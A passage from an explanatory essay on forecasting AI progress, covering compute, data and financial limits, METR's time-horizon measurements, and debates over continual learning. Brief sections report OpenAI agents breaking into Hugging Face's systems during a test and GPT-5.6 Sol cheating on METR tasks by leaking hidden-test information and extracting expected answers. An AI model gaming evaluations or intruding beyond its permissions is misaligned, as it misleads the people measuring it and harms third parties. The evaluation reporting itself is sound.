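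The need for chips to exchange data during training could limit growth before any of this. Training is a series of updates to the model, and each update must finish before the next begins. Chips within a data centre have to exchange data as they work, and dividing a run among more chips leaves each with less work to do between exchanges. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) concludes that this limits scaling beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of the 2030 target, and that developers might reach that size around late 2027. Processing many more tokens (word pieces) per update might avoid the problem. If it doesn't, the largest runs will use a shrinking fraction of their chips' full speed. Exchanging data between data centres is a looser limit. If data centres across the United States share a run and need 110 milliseconds to exchange results after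 each update, they can make about 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations, far above the 2030 target.

### Training data

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of public human-written text with the growth of training sets. They forecast that training sets would grow to roughly the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is optimal for their size.

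Epoch AI's 2024 study estimates the largest training run that the stock of text would allow. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, roughly 30 times the largest known training set at the time. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a model trained on 30 times the data should have 30 times the parameters, so training it takes about 900 times the compute. The text would therefore support a run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ operations, which developers would reach in about 2029 if training compute grew fourfold a year. Images, audio and video could raise the limit.

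The date when training text runs out can shift by years, for the same amount of text, depending on how many tokens a model needs per parameter and how often text can be repeated. The usual Chinchilla figure is 20 tokens per parameter, but *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, suggests that 240 may be best for sparse models, which use only a small part of their network for each token. At 240, the same text supports a model with a twelfth as many active parameters and a training run with a twelfth as much compute, or about 7 × 10²⁷ operations. Starting from Grok 4, developers would reach that limit in 2027. However, they can apparently repeat text about five times without losing much. Five times the tokens also allow five times the parameters, which raises the limit 25-fold to about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations, close to the 2030 target.

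Villalobos and colleagues named synthetic data, which models generate, as a possible way past the limit on human text. Reinforcement learning has made this more practical. A model tries many problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that worked. Developers can also save the correct solutions as training text for the next model. This approach depends more on compute and a supply of problems with checkable answers than on new human writing, so human text could run out as forecast without slowing AI progress.

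This works less well where answers are hard to check, as in business strategy. A data shortage would therefore probably slow progress in other fields while mathematics and programming kept advancing. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland, one of its makers, guessed that modelling data properly would delay the milestones a bit. Partly for this reason, he put his own median for full automation of coding in mid-2032, although the model gave late 2030 with his inputs.

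### Why spending can't keep multiplying

The best-known argument for a slowdown around 2030 is financial. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so buying four times as much compute as the year before takes about three times as much money. Developers could manage that while their budgets were small, but total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth in compute would require total spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030.

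The companies that build most of the data centres are already running out of spare cash. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon was close to that point earlier in the year. The Next Web (2026) reports that its cash after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion over twelve months.

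Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off from 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion for 2026, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Such forecasts have a poor recent record. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January of that year to $730 billion by July.

Flat spending would still buy more compute each year as chips improve. The rough calculation in the table assumes that spending is constant after 2027, chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and no old chips are retired.

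| Year | New compute bought (2027 = 1) | Growth in the world's total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 2.5-fold |
| 2028 | 1.3 | 1.8-fold |
| 2029 | 1.7 | 1.6-fold |
| 2030 | 2.2 | 1.5-fold |

Compute never stops growing in this example, but within three years its growth falls well below the rate that most forecasts extrapolate.

The strongest reply is that developers can borrow against future revenue, and revenue has grown even faster than spending. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease and about $15.2 billion for data centres, which together make up nearly all of that sum. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The lenders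 describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

Most of these lenders weren't relying on Anthropic alone for repayment. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt that Broadcom backed, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it didn't back, which would also be repaid last in a default. A rise in the rate on unbacked debt would be an early sign that money is running short.

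The reply is convincing for the next two or three years but weaker after that. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year, and the bill has been growing fourfold annually. If that growth continued, the bill would reach about $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029. To bring in revenue on that scale, AI would have to add a great deal to the world's output quickly. Those who expect fast economic growth from AI can consistently reject the 2030 limit, but their forecast then relies on AI's economic effects to produce the compute it requires.

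Turning money into computers also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that investors will expand in steps, waiting to see returns before each one, and that each step will take longer than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

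That forecast started from spending growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI. In November 2026 Epoch AI measured growth of threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so the predicted slowdown hadn't begun. But the longest delays apply to clusters much larger than today's, which nobody has yet tried to build.

### What slower growth would do to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how far a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady exponential rates, from which they derived a simple rule:

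growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

Research compute here includes training and experiments. Growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute slows from quadrupling each year to doubling, its growth rate halves, and a time horizon that doubled every seven months now doubles every 14.

The rule requires time horizon to follow a power law in training compute when the algorithms stay the same, so that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share training methods. They estimated most of the time horizons indirectly from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted both families fairly well and implies that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The curve levelled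 off slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. It assumes the 2029–2030 rate continues afterwards. Under these assumptions, AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. For example, if task length doubles every seven months before 2028 and every 14 months after, a milestone two doublings past that point is 14 months late, and one six doublings past it is three and a half years late.

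When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling-off, their projected delays grew, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability. Counting researchers as a separate input made little difference. With them included, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

More recent data cast doubt on the rule. In the data behind the rule, OpenAI's compute and its time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. By April 2026 AI Futures Project was using a doubling time of four months for time horizons, which is eightfold growth a year. Under the rule, compute should also have grown about eightfold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the move to reasoning models. If that was a one-time gain, the rule could still describe what happens when compute growth slows. If algorithms can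 keep improving without more compute, the delays will be shorter. The model assumes that AI will not speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute. METR's researchers took a middle position in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expecting limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and more work on algorithms to make up for part of the loss.

### Deliberate slowdowns

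Developers can also pause training even when they have all the inputs they need. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

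Pauses this short hardly change a forecast. When training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 5% in two weeks. Data centre construction also continues during a pause in training, so a developer restarts with more chips and can make up some of the lost time. A long pause that covered every leading developer, or one that also stopped data centre construction, would matter much more.

Most timeline models leave out decisions to pause or slow AI development. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in chip sales and spending, but a pause depends on accidents, rivals and governments. Including pauses would also make a forecast harder to test, because a late milestone could mean either that the model was wrong about the technology or that people chose to wait. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown avoids this confusion, but only if the forecaster says in advance how long and how widespread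 a pause must be to count as one. Otherwise, the forecaster could use a two-week pause at one company to excuse a date that was wrong by years.

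## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

A forecaster who extrapolates compute still has to guess what the resulting models will be able to do. Forecasters can also extrapolate ability itself, and they most often do this with a measure called the time horizon. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025.

### From timed tasks to a trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes a full working day. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

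METR then hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it use tools and work in steps, tries each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

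Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50% for any β. For 80% success, (t / h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). When β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of the models in the 2025 paper.

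The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line, which means a constant doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would fix only some of the failures. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because people or AIs could divide them up and work in parallel.

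### Readings from 2025 to late 2026

In a 2025 paper, METR found that models' 50% horizons, the length of tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together and leave the growth rate about the same. By extrapolating the trend, METR estimated that horizons would reach one work-month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

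In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised suite of 228 tasks and new estimates for 14 models, including these:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

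The doubling time in the new data depends on the starting year. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks, since the old suite gave 165 days rather than 131 for the period since 2023, with a mostly overlapping set of models. The revision lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any change in the models.

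The 89-day figure probably overstates the underlying pace. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

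Models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May of that year, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, so the rise to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes implies a doubling every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, horizons doubled about every 113 days. Two models with wide confidence intervals are too little evidence to be sure, but a doubling time of around four months seems safer to extrapolate from than one of three.

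In March, METR (2026) fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by more than older ones'. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, fell from about 14 hours to about 12.

The suite then stopped giving usable measurements for the best models. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) started testing GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In September METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition, with added restrictions, to train a small language model quickly.

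METR published an updated time horizon plot on 20 November with the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

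### From 12 hours to a month, a year or a career

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is a good starting point for an example because it is the last firm figure before the task suite's ceiling. A work-month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long. The horizon must therefore double log(13.9) / log(2) = 3.8 times, which takes 15 months at four months per doubling. The table repeats this calculation for longer tasks, counting from February 2026.

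| Required 50% horizon | Doublings | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months (August 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |
| 125 work-years (250,000 hours) | 14.3 | 57 months (November 2030) | 100 months (June 2034) |

The forecast date depends as much on the required horizon as on how fast the horizon doubles. A forecaster who requires 125 work-years and expects fast doubling gets nearly the same date as one who requires one work-year and expects slow doubling. The starting horizon matters much less, since using 14 hours instead of 12 moves every date in the four-month column by less than a month.

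Forecasters have little to guide them in choosing the requirement. In another note, METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most months-long human work involves collaboration. A task of 125 work-years might occupy 125 people for a year, and much of the difficulty would lie in dividing up and coordinating the work, which no task in METR's suite tests.

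*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, similarly extrapolates to tasks that take a workday, a workweek, a work-month and a work-year. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of models to get a range of dates. The paper acknowledges that this range reflects variation between models but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. The paper also drops any model with a horizon above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable numbers, but removing the highest values tends to flatten the fitted line and make the dates too late.

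### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of task length to take less time than the one before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the usual reason. An AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting several weeks should be able to use the same skills on tasks lasting several months. Going from one month to two would then require less new ability than going from one hour to two.

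A small change of this kind has a large effect on distant milestones. Suppose the first doubling after Opus 4.6 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a work-month after 13 months and 125 work-years after 31 months, compared with 15 and 57 months if every doubling takes four months. Infinitely many of these shrinking doublings take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029, which never happens with a constant doubling time. An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, because it would mean that the length of a task no longer affected whether the AI could do it.

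A commenter on Todd's post had moved away from this view. The commenter argued that if it were right, a junior developer who became good at tasks lasting several weeks would automatically be about as good as a senior developer at guiding a million-line project over several years, which plainly doesn't happen. This is a good objection to automatic transfer, though junior developers do eventually become senior ones. The forecast depends on how much extra training an AI would need for each further step in task length.

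For models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted METR's data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, but it could equally be a one-time switch to a faster exponential.

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario came with a forecast of this type that could be tested early. Its faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August, another commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve. Opus 4.6 was still at about one hour in February 2026. But Naam puts Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months later, at four hours. By that estimate, the best model reached four hours only about four months later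 than the curve predicted, a smaller miss than the commenter had reason to expect in August.

### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

The rival explanation for the faster growth is that developers found a cheap new way to improve models and will soon have used up most of the gains from it. Before 2024 they spent very little on reinforcement learning, so they could expand it quickly without increasing their total budgets as fast. As a hypothetical example, suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 10% in one year and to 50% in the next. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second. After that, its share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can soon grow only as fast as the total.

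The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicts that the boost will fade in 2026 or 2027 and the doubling time will return to about seven months, but that models will keep their gains. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, horizons would be about ten times longer than otherwise, a gain equal to about two years of progress at the old rate.

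The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar forecast for a different reason. He argues that inference scaling, which lets a model use more computing on each task, is the main cause of recent gains. Developers can't increase this forever either, because users pay for the extra computing every time they run the model. 30 times as much reasoning per task costs roughly 30 times as much, and repeating the gain would multiply the cost by 30 again. According to the forum post, progress will soon return to its pre-2024 rate if Ord is right, but the post also cites a response by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research.

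In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls fairly good arguments that rapidly expanding reinforcement learning would bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours on the task suite used at the time. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without producing a very large jump, and Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. This is evidence against a sudden leap, but reinforcement learning could still give a modest boost that later fades.

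The next table compares the three possibilities, again starting from 12 hours in February 2026.

| Assumption | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon in February 2028 | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months throughout | 96 hours | 770 hours | 30 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 125 hours | 5,000 hours | 22 |
| Doubling every four months for a year, then every seven | 96 hours | 315 hours | 43 |

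A measurement in February 2027 would hardly distinguish them, because the first two rows differ by a factor of only 1.3 after a year, while the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimated horizon. By February 2028 the differences would be large enough to detect, if METR could reliably measure horizons of several hundred hours.

For a while, the boost seemed to be fading, judging by 80% horizons. These rose from about 20 minutes for o3 to one hour for Opus 4.6 ten months later, doubling roughly every six months. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* described this as rapid improvement up to o3 followed by a return to the earlier slope. Mythos Preview then reached four hours, which erased most of the apparent slowdown. From o3 to Mythos, 80% horizons doubled every three to four months. Before METR's result came out, Todd warned that one model could be a fluke or reflect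 an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use.

There is indirect evidence for the months since. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's count and 16.4 a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's. By Naam's rule, both rates mean about three doublings a year, or one every four months. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have accelerated even more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures show no slowdown by autumn 2026,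 but the rule comes from models that METR could still measure and may not hold for stronger ones.

### Thin data at the top of the scale

Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of task lengths are expert estimates. Todd used Anthropic's benchmark scores to predict a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, which he noted was longer than any task in the suite.

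The human times also depend on who does the work. METR once gave fixes from its own software projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched the prediction from the contractors' times and fell short of the prediction from the maintainers' times. At that ratio, a 12-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. A forecast of when AI could replace experienced staff should therefore add two to four doublings, or 9 to 17 months at the four-month rate, though the slope stays the same if the ratio is constant.

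METR also counts only successful attempts when it times people. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Those who failed might have needed much more time, so the recorded lengths of hard tasks may be too short. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR drew its testers from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. More testers would reduce the error but not remove the difference between a newcomer and somebody who knows the project.

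Cheating affects the other half of the measurement, the AI's success rate. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. If evaluators count these runs as successes, the horizon partly measures skill at cheating, but counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly.

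### The gap between 50% and 80%

Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, a ratio of 14. In the 2025 paper, the ratio was between four and six. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Under this model, the 50% horizon would be only about three times the 80% horizon.

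A ratio of 14 means that β in METR's formula is about 0.53, so success falls very slowly as tasks get longer, and small errors can change the 50% horizon substantially. If the measured success rate near the 50% horizon is five percentage points too high, the estimated horizon will be 47% too long with β at 0.53, compared with 26% too long with β at 0.86. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* suspected that this kind of noise had inflated recent 50% horizons, and one reported that some METR staff thought so too.

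Requiring 80% success also makes the forecast later. The starting horizon is then one hour instead of 12, so a work-month is 7.4 doublings away instead of 3.8. At one doubling every four months, that adds more than a year. Some jobs need a success rate far above 80%, but METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

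### Clean tasks and messy work

The 2025 paper scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, to check whether clear-cut tasks overstate what AI can do. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. If that continues, messiness would delay the milestone by a fixed number of doublings. The forum post *interpreting the metr time horizons post* discusses a more pessimistic guess, that the length of realistic tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every seven months, the old rate, even if benchmark horizons grow faster. By the post's estimate, this would delay the milestone by another two years.

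Tests from November 2026 confirm that the gap is large. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

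OpenAI's internal figures make it possible to estimate how fast the gap is closing. The Russian article reports that its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's kind of curve through each pair of success rates gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
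|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. This helps explain why Naam, looking at the same company, finds real-world progress far slower than the forecasts. At 80% success, he gets a horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer than these.

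The calculation extrapolates far from two data points per curve, especially at 80%. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. An average also leaves out large differences between tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Taken at face value, the 50% figures imply that AI would be able to complete a work-month of real research at OpenAI in spring 2029, about 31 months after October 2026. That is two years later than the date given by extending the benchmark trend from Opus 4.6. The 80% figures imply a date after 2040, but that date would move by years if either of the two 80% measurements were a few minutes longer.

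## Claims that current methods lack a necessary ability

Extrapolating task lengths assumes that models will reach the milestone if they keep improving. Many people with long timelines think today's methods lack some ability that the milestone requires, such as learning from experience, so task lengths could keep growing for years without models reaching it. In the formula for years remaining, their claim makes the required level infinite for current methods. The date then depends on when somebody invents a better method, which forecasters can't predict directly from trends in compute or test scores.

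A missing ability blocks a milestone only if the gap is real, the milestone requires the ability, and developers can't use scale or engineering to work around it. Sceptics tend to argue for the first condition and assume the other two. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the gap is real, a 50% chance that the milestone requires the ability if so, and a 50% chance that no workaround exists if both are true. The chance that the gap blocks the milestone is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%.

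### Learning from experience

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models can't learn on the job as people do (Patel 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that it never improved. A human editor notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes and gets better over the months, while a model starts every session with the same abilities. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and handing notes on what went wrong to the next student. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same chance that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

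A model's knowledge is in its parameters, also called weights, which developers normally stop adjusting before release. They can't simply keep training the model, because new training tends to overwrite what it already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago and still find it in large language models. Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay himself, the model began making good suggestions for the next paragraph, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would have a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November of that year, Patel (2026) still said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

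Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considered continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible gaps in current methods, but he wasn't sure that automating AI research required either. In December 2025, he suggested several workarounds. An AI could keep its experience in a huge store of files and look things up as needed. Developers could regularly update the model's weights and quickly build practice environments for new skills. They could also train one model on the experience of every deployed agent, which might make up for how little it learns from each example.

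Large context stores need a lot of memory. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B keeps 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it reads, so a million tokens of experience would take 320 gigabytes for a single user. The model's weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, 35 million times less. Newer designs need less memory for context, and agents can save more by summarizing old parts of a session, but summaries leave things out. Dwarkesh Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

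Weight updates take up no extra memory, but the model learns very little from each example. The programming tool Cursor has a model that learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which edits users will accept. No single company produces that much data about its own habits. Pooling experience from many agents helps a model learn lessons that many users share, but it does little to teach it facts about one workplace.

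A newer technique, on-policy self-distillation, may reduce this problem. After a long session, developers train the original model to make the same predictions as a copy that has the whole session in its context. This doesn't require a checkable final answer, and it provides feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. The copy still has to learn the right things in context first. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 a model might work with someone for a week and then, through this technique, absorb what it had learned.

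Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks human-style learning probably doesn't matter. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi summarizes Amodei's view that learning in context falls between human short-term and long-term learning. In reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI fell short of people in software engineering mostly because it was confused or bad at acting as an agent, not because it couldn't learn on the job. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people.

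One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied to the same essay that most of their disagreement was about whether AI will automate coding before continual learning is solved. If it does, research will speed up, and a solution to continual learning that would otherwise come in 2032 could come in 2028. Patel's objection to AI as a general employee could then be correct without AGI arriving much later. This depends on whether AI research is itself a job that people can do well only after months of experience.

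### Learning from few examples

Continual learning is difficult partly because models need so many examples. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though for 10 to 100 trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000 to 500,000. Sensory input probably doesn't explain the difference. Counting everything people see and hear would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people miss much of that input and have the same general intelligence.

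Larger models learn more from each example, so a model as big as a brain might seem to solve the problem. The Chinchilla scaling laws imply that it wouldn't. They give a model's prediction error as

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the most efficient use of compute makes the parameter term about 0.82 times as large as the data term. In an infinitely large model the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow 1.82-fold without increasing the total error. D can then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Even infinite size therefore saves less than a factor of ten, so people must learn in a way that these laws don't describe.

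Developers can often afford to be this inefficient because they pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of a skill and then use the result in billions of sessions. This works for common office tasks, but it depends on being able to practise them repeatedly. Patel thinks AI has improved slowly at using websites partly because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of websites, but nobody can rerun an election or the first five years of a business thousands of times.

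AI research falls between these cases. An agent can repeat small experiments on its developer's own computers and check the results automatically, but it can't repeat a training run that takes months and a large share of the company's chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new paradigms to become sample-efficient. Even if so, there may be enough repeatable work for AI to speed up the search for them.

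### Physical understanding, abstraction and reliability

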